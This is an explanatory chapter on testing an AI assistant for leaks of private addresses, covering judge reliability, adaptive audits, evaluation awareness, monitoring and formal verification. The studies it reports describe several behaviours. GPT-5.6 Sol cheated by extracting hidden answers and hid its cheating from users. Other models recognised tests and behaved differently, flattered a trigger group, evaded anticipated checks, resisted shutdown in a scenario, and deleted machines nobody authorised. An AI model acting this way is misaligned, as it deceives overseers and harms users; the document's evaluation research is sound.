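Judges agreed closely with people in some studies. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels that models gave to their own test questions. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two judges with three people on 80 examples of unsafe or safe behaviour. A judge and a person gave the same score out of five 86.7% of the time for the models' final answers and 84.7% of the time for their reasoning. Two people gave the same score for the reasoning 80.9% of the time. Gupta and colleagues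 labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand, and their best judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with their own. They had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes, which probably raised the correlation.

Other results are much worse. Awuni and colleagues assembled a panel of judges that matched human verdicts on only 57.1% of 266 pairs of answers. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%. People had often disagreed with each other, and the 266 pairs were those on which two of them gave the same verdict. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the panel's choice of winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

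A judge's reliability also depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that six judges were fairly consistent about violence but unreliable about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while other judges mostly accepted it.

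High agreement can also be misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated answers into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. One judge was consistent in 98.7% of comparisons on the safety of advice, but it scored only 0.09 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

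If one of the assistant's 10,000 answers contains an address, a judge that approves every answer agrees with a careful human reader 99.99% of the time but misses the only leak. A better check of the judge is to write 100 answers that reveal an address in different ways, such as "number fourteen on Mill Lane", and count how many it catches. The office also needs to know how often the judge flags harmless answers.

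### What a fixed list of questions would miss

Despite these limits, an adaptive search can find failures that a fixed test suite would miss. A suite covers only the situations its writers thought of, and its questions don't change in response to the assistant's answers. An auditor can respond to a hesitant answer by claiming to be calling from a hospital and repeating the question. Anthropic argues that models now have too many possible behaviours for people to test by hand.

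Searches have found failures that few people would have thought to test for. In Petri's first trials, models allowed to act on their own sometimes tried to report their employers for wrongdoing. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as pouring clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Perez and colleagues found that their chatbot gave out real people's phone numbers as its own contact details. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor found clear sabotage even by models that sabotaged less than 1% of ordinary users' coding tasks.

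AuditBench also contains a case similar to the carer problem. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed the model that flattered only Anthropic's researchers, because the investigator had no reason to claim to be one. A different tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The users it invented often said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a possible trigger to test. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs in one group of models and 14 of 16 in another.

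Finding a leak that occurs once in a million calls takes many calls with random sampling, but an auditor might find it within a few hundred conversations.

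## When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

Suppose the contractor draws 10,000 of last year's calls at random, sees no leaks and correctly calculates that the failure rate is below 0.03%. The office may still have a much higher rate of leaks next year. Callers may ask different things, or the judge that checked the answers may have missed some leaks. The assistant may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, and somebody may change it after testing.

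### Different callers

If the distribution of calls changes after the tests, the size of the error depends on how it changes. As long as no call becomes more than ten times as likely as it was last year, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, so the limit rises to 0.3%. Calls of a kind missing from last year's logs are a bigger problem, because the tests give no information about them. If the office takes on a new benefit and 1% of next year's calls are of a new kind, the limit rises to about 1%, even if the other 99% are like last year's. With 200,000 calls a year, that allows just over 2,000 leaks instead of 60.

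Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, measured what happens when a confidence threshold set on one group of questions is reused on another. A small model answers a multiple-choice question and states how confident it is. If its confidence reaches the threshold, the system uses the answer, and otherwise it passes the question to a person. Shen set thresholds on school science questions so that at most 20% of the answers the system used would be wrong. Shen then applied the same thresholds to TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions.

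| Model | Questions answered | Wrong answers among them | Certified on science questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | Yes |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | No |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | No |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | No |

All five models exceeded the permitted 20% error rate, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. A threshold was certified if the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its error rate, based on 200 science questions, was below 20%. Three of the models had no certified threshold, so the thresholds they used were weakly supported from the start. But Qwen2.5-7B had one, and at that threshold it was wrong on only 10.8% of the new science questions it answered.

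The thresholds failed because the models were about as confident on the harder questions as on the easier ones. Llama3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 50.7%, but the typical stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on every question set. Adjusting the confidence scores separately for each set reduced Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, though the system then answered only about a third of the questions. The adjustment made no difference to Llama3.1-8B, because its confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

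These models are small, and switching from school science to popular misconceptions is a bigger change than most offices would see in a year. Test questions can also be out of date before anyone uses them. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not produce the same failures or failure rates as current private traffic, because people now use AI differently.

A company with recent user conversations can test a new model on those instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper OpenAI published in June 2026, describes having the new model continue real conversations from a recent model. OpenAI used this method to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns in ChatGPT would break the company's harassment policy, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July.

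To check the method, OpenAI replayed the older GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the results with what that model had originally written. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misbehaviour such as misrepresenting finished work. Some of the errors for misbehaviour were too large to be chance. The comparison used the same conversations for both sets of results, so it doesn't include the error that arises when next month's users ask different things. The benefits office could replay last month's calls in the same way, but it would see only one new answer per call and not how the caller would respond to it.

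### A judge that misses leaks

The limit of 0.03% assumes that the oracle recognises every leak. If it catches only a share $s$ of them, a call produces a flag with probability $sp$ instead of $p$, so the calculation for a clean run becomes

$$(1-sp)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{sn}.$$

If 10,000 tests produce no flags, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.03% with a judge that catches every leak, 0.0375% with a judge that catches 80% of them, and 0.3% with a script that catches only one in ten.

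The office also has to estimate $s$. Suppose the judge catches 80 of the 100 leaking answers that the contractor wrote to check it. The true share could easily be lower than 80%, since 100 answers are a small sample. If the office allows a 2.5% chance of error for the judge and another 2.5% for the calls, it can be confident only that the judge catches at least 71% of such leaks and that the failure rate is below about 0.052%.

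This correction works if every leak has the same 80% chance of being caught. A real judge is more likely to catch some kinds of leak than others. It might catch every address written in figures and none written in words, and score 80% because 80 of the contractor's 100 examples were in figures. If the assistant only leaks addresses in words, the judge will miss every leak, and the clean run puts no upper limit on how often the assistant leaks.

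False alarms are easier to deal with, because someone can read the flagged answers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a model acting as judge flagged several transcripts for sabotage. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, read a subset of them and found that every flag in it was wrong. Finding the misses means reading answers that the judge passed, which is slow when leaks are rare. If someone read 1,000 of those answers and found no leak, the result would only show that fewer than 0.3% of the answers the judge passed contain one.

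### Three results from the same runs

Sometimes a test is hard to score because of disagreement about what counts as success. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

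| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The intervals account for chance but not for the choice of rule. A reader who saw only the first row would think an answer of 71 hours very unlikely. More runs would narrow the intervals without settling which row was right. METR does not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

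METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model in the same set-up, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. Before testing begins, the benefits office needs to decide which borderline answers count as leaks. The number of failures will depend on whether it counts cases where the assistant gives only a postcode or confirms an address that the caller has already guessed.

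### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can make results misleading even when the sample is random and the scoring is perfect. Suppose the assistant never leaks when it thinks it is being tested, and it thinks so in 99% of test calls but only 1% of real ones. Then only about 100 of the contractor's 10,000 test calls show how the assistant behaves when it thinks a call is real, so even with no leaks in the test, the failure rate in use could be about 3%.

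The simplest way to look for evaluation awareness is to search a model's answers, and its written reasoning if available, for remarks about being tested. Souly and colleagues did this in scenarios where a model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The GPT-5.6 system card gives figures from similar searches by the same institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

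| Model | Tests | Samples that mentioned testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute, sabotage | 26.5% (36.3% with written reasoning) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | UK institute, sabotage | 12.7% (17.1% with written reasoning) |
| GPT-5.5, one version | Apollo | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK institute, sabotage | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK institute, continuing sabotage already begun | 9% |

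GPT-5.6 Sol's rate varied fivefold depending on the tests, so no single figure describes the model. A fall between versions is also hard to interpret. Apollo points out that GPT-5.6 Sol may recognise tests less often than GPT-5.5, or may recognise them just as often but say so less.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example of this ambiguity. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor an answer. While an earlier model, o3, was being trained to solve hard problems, the share of alignment-test samples in which it remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

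In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, later training reduced metagaming from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or was still working out what graders wanted without writing it down. In another scenario, where the model learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences for it, both rates rose with later training.

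### Making tests look like real use

If a model can't tell a test from real use, it can't behave differently in the two. Souly and colleagues therefore tried to make their tests hard to recognise. They took logs of the institute's staff using a coding assistant, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in a simulated environment built on Petri. They showed Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from a test. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

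The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable as tests in the same environment. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from a fake-looking environment, such as implausible database results, from awareness that comes from the task itself. Better simulation can remove only the first kind. A test with a suspicious task can still be a fair guide to behaviour in use if real callers sometimes make the same strange request, because the assistant may suspect a test on those calls too.

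Real use sometimes looks like a test to a model. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts for realism, and it confidently labelled some genuine coding sessions as tests. It was especially suspicious of genuine conversations that contained harmful requests. A model might also mistake a genuine call for a test if the caller were trying to trick the benefits office into revealing an address.

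Kissane and colleagues measured how realistic tests were by showing a judge a test transcript beside a real one and asking which was the test. The win rate is how often the judge is wrong, so it would be 50% if the two kinds were indistinguishable. In the main experiment, an auditor model asked a coding assistant to fix a bug without altering the tests, one of which no honest solution could pass. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code to work from raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

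The more realistic tests did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This is mildly reassuring, but the judge still identified the test about two-thirds of the time, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic tests, with wide margins of error. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, realistic materials did little to raise the win rate. It stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials then raised it only to 19.3%.

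### Does awareness make results look better or worse?

The usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test, which makes test results look too good. Some experiments support this. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. Hobbhahn also describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing these patterns may change more than awareness, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain.

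The best comparison with real use found the opposite, with all six models doing worse in the tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents behaved in tests and in similar real use when they met a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle during a long task. An office that relied on such a test would be too pessimistic about the assistant and might reject a version that was safe enough.

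Models' assumptions about what a test is for may help explain the gap between tests and real use. In an experiment in the same study, telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference to their scores, but telling them what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved scores substantially in opposite directions. The gap was also largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. With only six models, that pattern could have another cause, but the experiment does show that assumptions about a test's purpose can change the result.

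Models often get that purpose wrong. In one of Apollo's assessments of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform, the model was completely mistaken about the aim in about 70% of samples. An assistant that mistook a privacy test for a helpfulness test might read out an address it would withhold on a real call, while one that guessed correctly might withhold an address it would give out on a real call. So the office can't correct its results by assuming real use is always worse or multiplying the failure rate by a standard factor.

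Replayed conversations have an advantage here because nearly everything in them comes from real use. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports very little metagaming in its replays and much more in some purpose-built tests, particularly impossible coding tasks.

### A changed assistant under the same name

Even a perfect test describes only the version that the contractor tested, and versions can change quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol to replace a model it had released only a week earlier, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models. The new version scored 12 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A model can also change without getting a new name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that ChatGPT subscribers were getting a new GPT-5.6 Sol while users of the company's Codex and Work products stayed on the July version. A test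 report that gives only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore doesn't identify which version the contractor tested.

The office can also change the assistant's behaviour without changing the model. If it lets the assistant search scanned letters, the model may receive addresses from a source that no test included. New instructions can matter just as much. OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol take more actions that its users hadn't wanted when its standing instructions stressed persistence, so the office would have good reason to test again after adding an instruction such as "don't end the call until you have solved the caller's problem".

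To find out whether a model has changed, the office can save some answers from the version it tested, put the same prompts to the current one, and use a hypothesis test to compare the two sets. Call the saved answers $x$ and the new ones $y$, and let $k$ be a measure of how similar two answers are. One way to measure the difference between the sets is

$$D = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)},$$

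where each bar means an average over all pairs. $D$ is large when answers resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set.

Suppose the old version refused a request in 90 of 100 runs and transferred the caller to a person in the other 10, while the new version refused in 75 and transferred in 25. If $k$ is 1 for two answers of the same kind and 0 otherwise, $D$ is $0.15^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.045$. To see whether chance could explain a difference this large, a program randomly splits all 200 answers into two sets of 100, recalculates $D$, and repeats this thousands of times. Only about 1% of the splits give a $D$ of at least 0.045, so by the usual 5% standard, the office can conclude that the assistant has changed.

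If the test finds no difference, the office can't conclude that the assistant is the same. Suppose the new version leaks an address once in 1,000 answers and the old one never does. Then 100 answers from the new version have a 90% chance of containing no leak. With 10,000 answers from each version, there would be about ten leaks, all from the new one, and a random shuffle would put all ten on the new version's side only about once in 1,000 tries. But the office would have to compare leaks specifically, because ten leaks among 10,000 answers would barely change a general measure of similarity.

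The test can also detect changes that don't matter, such as a new greeting in every answer. An office that ran it every day at the 5% standard would also get about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. The test is most useful as an easy way to notice a silent update. After an update, the office needs new random calls to set a limit for the new version, because a change in the answers doesn't show whether leaks have become more or less common.

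### Monitoring in use

Monitoring means checking the deployed assistant's answers to real callers, so it avoids some of the problems with tests. It also keeps adding evidence. If a judge that catches 80% of leaks flags nothing in a year of 200,000 calls, and its misses are random, the upper limit on that year's failure rate is about 0.002%. Applying this limit to the following year again requires assuming that callers and the assistant will stay the same.

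Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and staff saw kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and then built new tests from those failures.

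The GPT-5.6 system card describes an incident found by monitoring inside the company. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. A tester could have written this scenario in advance, but only after imagining that an assistant might substitute one machine for another.

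A monitor still depends on its oracle, so a script that misses addresses written in words during testing will miss them in use too. Models may also act differently when they expect a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks it anticipated, and often described its cheating in its reasoning but not in its messages to users. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported fairly open misbehaviour, but said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring as one method alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, each of which has its own gaps.

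Monitoring also can't raise an alarm about a leak until the assistant has produced one. At a failure rate of 0.03%, the benefits office would have a leak about every six days. A judge that catches 80% of leaks would raise its first alarm after 1.25 leaks on average, whereas a script that catches one in ten would take ten leaks, or about two months. Starting with 5% of callers would not lower the average number of leaks before the first alarm, which depends only on the share of leaks the monitor catches, but it would reduce the number of further leaks while staff investigated. If the check runs after the answer has gone out, the caller in the first case already has the address.

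## What can be proved about the network itself

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, while testing, sampling and monitoring examine the assistant on one input at a time. Such a proof is possible because a trained network is a fixed series of arithmetic steps, and a program can carry out those steps on ranges of numbers instead of single numbers.

### Calculating with ranges

A neuron that computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ subtracts one input from the other, then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative results with zero. If $x_1$ can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and $x_2$ anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the difference is smallest at $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$ and largest at $1.1 - 0.4 = 0.7$. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the output lies in [0.3, 0.7] for every possible pair of inputs.

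A program can do this for each neuron in a layer, pass the resulting ranges to the next layer, and so on to the last layer. Suppose a small classifier outputs one score for "withhold the address" and another for "release it". If the lowest possible score for "withhold" is above the highest possible score for "release", the classifier withholds the address for every input in the starting ranges. The method is sound, meaning it never certifies a false claim.

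A verifier can still fail to certify something true. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, $x - x$ is always 0. A verifier that treats the two terms as separate ranges gets [−1, 1], because it doesn't track that both terms are the same number.

Networks are full of such links because the neurons in a layer all take input from the same neurons in the layer before. Suppose one layer turns $a$ and $b$ into $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the next layer does the same, which gives $2a$ and $2b$. If $a$ and $b$ lie in [−1, 1], the true outputs lie in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4]. After 20 such layers, the calculated range is 1,024 times as wide as the true one.

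Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. Interval bounds proved that it did so in a region covering 49% of the square, but not in one covering 64%. For the whole square, the calculated lower bound on the output was 0.0002. The bounds may have been loose, or the output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere, since the network's accuracy on a grid of points was only 95%.

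### Exact answers

For a network this small, a program could find out which. Each hidden neuron is either on, passing its value forward, or off, giving zero. The boundary between on and off is a straight line across the square of inputs, and the 32 lines cut the square into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the output changes linearly, so its lowest value is at a corner. Checking all the corners gives the true minimum.

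A network with 300 hidden neurons has up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids checking them one by one. It looks for an input that breaks the property, at first ignoring the ReLU rule and solving only the linear equations. It then repairs neurons whose values break the rule, and splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the repairs keep failing. If every case is impossible, no input breaks the property, and the property is proved.

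The standard test for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some properties of these networks originally took days to check, and some checks never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that three tools in the contest solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The best tools now use bounds to determine the state of most neurons and split into cases only for the rest.

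| Networks | Weights | Problems settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A tool settles a problem by proving the property or by finding an input that breaks it. The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard the problem is. If an input can change only slightly, most neurons stay on or stay off, so the tool has few cases to check separately. Some of the VGG16 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers were much smaller than VGG16, but they use more complicated arithmetic, and the team that proposed those problems had removed the easy ones.

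The proofs depend on the tools being correct. In one set of 50 problems, every problem had a deliberately hidden counterexample, yet one tool claimed to have proved 12 of them and another 18. Some inputs also broke a property on one computer but not on another, because of rounding. Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained the Hypothesis testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof which treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact is irrelevant to the real network. That seems too strong when the property holds by a wide margin, and some tools allow for rounding. But the objection matters when the margin is small, such as when two tokens are nearly tied.

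### Transformers

Language models use a design called the transformer. Its attention step multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, which makes its output hard to bound. For example, if $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most $q$ and at most $k$, but either limit can be loose. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use a weighted average of two such limits, which is also a valid limit, and search for the weights that give the tightest final result.

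The method was tested on models that judge whether a review is positive, with up to six layers and 512 numbers per token. Each test varied one word. For the six-layer models, the method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. The search took 974 seconds on average for one set of reviews, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier method. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports tighter interval bounds, with a larger improvement in deeper networks.

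Attention then turns its scores into shares with softmax, the exponential formula that also turns token scores into probabilities, so every share depends on every token's score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) calculates the exact worst case for this step when each score is known only to lie within a range. In the worst case, every score is at one end of its range. $K$ tokens give $2^K$ such combinations, but a program that sorts the tokens by how much they contribute to the result needs to check only $K+1$.

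On small models that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, this raised the share of images certified from 20.3% to 77.8% at one level of pixel change. On models that recognise all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In a separate test on artificial attention problems, the share of cases certified fell as inputs grew longer, from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Some of that decline reflects a real loss of robustness, because attacks also came closer to succeeding on the longer inputs.

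The benefits assistant may have thousands of tokens in its context, and it writes whole answers instead of choosing between two labels. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that exact solvers and bounding methods still apply only to small networks. It predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights.

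### Proving something about generated text

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats the network as a black box and checks the texts it can generate from one prompt. Like the tree searches for rare failures, the paper's program follows only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen total probability or a maximum number, and groups the rest together. A standard program called a model checker then calculates the exact probability of reaching a text with the property of interest.

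For the model Gemma, it takes three tokens on average to cover 90% of the probability for the next token. Keeping three at each step gives 59,049 possible texts after ten tokens and about $7 \times 10^{23}$ after 50. If each step keeps exactly 90%, the ten-token texts cover only about 35% of the total probability, and an address could still appear in the texts that make up the other 65%.

The result would be much stronger if the deployed decoder also discarded every token outside the same three. The tree would then contain every possible sequence of the assistant's first ten tokens, though still for only one prompt.

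### Proofs built on an explanation

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to prove something about it with far less calculation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to try them all.

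The researchers examined the weights and worked out the method the networks had learned. A network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies what it attends to. This explanation let them check a smaller set of cases, such as sequences with at most three different numbers, and derive a limit for the rest.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
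|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate parts of the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof needs about four million times less calculation than trying every input, but it cannot rule out errors on nearly 790,000 sequences. The explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, so the proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. Over many components, this worst-case error can grow until the proof guarantees nothing, even if the real errors are tiny. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle.

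*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes later uses of the approach to judge explanations, since a faithful explanation should produce a tighter limit from a shorter proof. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes another method, relating kinds of transformer to simpler machines whose abilities mathematicians already understand. For an office with a rule that something must never happen, either method would have to rule out every failure, which a high average accuracy does not do.

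### Why exact verification is hard

For ReLU networks, deciding whether any input in a region breaks a property is NP-complete when the region and the property are linear conditions. Anyone can quickly check a proposed input by running the network. But a method that always decided the question quickly would also solve thousands of other problems with no known fast solution. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

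The reason is that ReLU neurons can do logic. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$1 - \max(0,\, 1 - a - b)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. It therefore computes "$a$ or $b$". Someone can build a logic puzzle into a network so that an input breaks the property exactly when it solves the puzzle.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as networks grow, and doesn't determine how long any particular proof will take. The 2025 contest included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables, and three tools settled all of them. Developers can also make a proof easier to find by training the network so that its bounds stay tight.

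Rice's theorem, from 1953, is a stronger kind of limit. By this theorem, no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. The theorem relies on programs that can run for an unlimited time. A fixed network with a limited context and answer length always stops, and it has a finite number of inputs. Rice's theorem therefore does not directly apply, as Agarwal acknowledges, because a program could in principle try every input, although there are far too many to do this in practice.

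In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no procedure can always tell whether a safety property will survive the next change an assistant makes to its own program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system can be verified, though the calculation may be far too long. A developer could preserve the property by letting the assistant install only changes that come with a checked proof of safety, but this would also rule out safe changes that nobody can prove safe.

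### Agarwal's trilemma

In March 2026, Agarwal argued that no procedure for verifying alignment (whether a system reliably pursues its intended aims) can have three properties at once:

- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system
- generality: it covers every possible input
- tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size

A version from May replaces generality with completeness, the requirement that the procedure certify every aligned system. The two requirements differ, since a method can cover every input and still fail to certify some safe systems.

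A method can have any two of the properties in the May version. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can be extremely slow. Interval bounds are sound and fast but fail to prove many true properties. Testing every system and approving those that score above a threshold is fast, and it is complete if "aligned" means passing the test, but it may approve a system that fails outside the test.

The trilemma is about a single procedure that has to work for all systems. It does not rule out a proof about one system, especially one designed to be easy to verify. For example, suppose the benefits office replaces its assistant with a program that answers every question with "Please visit the office." A one-line proof shows that this program never reveals a client's address, and that proof is sound and covers every input.

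The two arguments behind the May version also differ in which verifiers they cover. One uses NP-completeness, so it applies to verifiers that read the weights, assuming that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems. The other covers a verifier that sees only the system's answers to a limited number of queries and so can't distinguish two systems that agree on all of them, which is the familiar limit of finite testing. Interval bounds are computed from the weights, so their failure to certify more than about half of the square in Agarwal's experiment does not illustrate the second argument, and an exact solver could easily settle the question for that network.

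### Properties that nobody can write as a formula

A solver needs a specification, which is a precise statement of the property and the conditions under which it should hold. "The classifier keeps withholding the address if each input number changes by at most 0.01" is easy to write down:

$$\text{if } |x'_i - x_i| \le 0.01 \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } s_{\text{withhold}}(x') > s_{\text{release}}(x').$$

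Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the changed one and $s$ is a score. There is no comparable formula for "the answer is harmful". Even the formula available for the address rule, the script's search for stored addresses, misses reworded addresses.

The inputs that a proof should cover are also hard to specify. The office would like a proof for every rewording of the carer's question, but two sentences with the same meaning may have very different numbers inside the model. A small region around one word may contain hardly any other words, as Liu and colleagues admit of their method. A proof for that region would cover infinitely many points that match no text a caller could type, and perhaps none of the rewordings that matter.

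The sentence classifiers in the 2025 contest were built to address this problem. Their designers reword a sentence in many ways, use a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. A solver then checks whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The best tool proved this for 433 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 647. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

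An office could use a judge model's score to define "harmful", since the judge is also a network and "the judge's score stays below 0.5" is a formula. But the proof would rely on the judge's scores even where they are wrong, and the solver would have to handle two large networks instead of one.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers prove things about an AI system's effects on the world, and not just about its outputs. Their proposal has three parts:

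- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the benefits office, the specification might be that a client's former partner has less than a one in a million chance of learning the client's address from the assistant. The world model would have to describe who calls, what they already know and what they could work out from an answer. For example, a former partner who knows the client's town might need only the name of the nearest school to find the address.

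Hatfield-Dodds objects that this moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches reality. That effort might be better spent working directly on what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also says in the talk that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for current verification tools.

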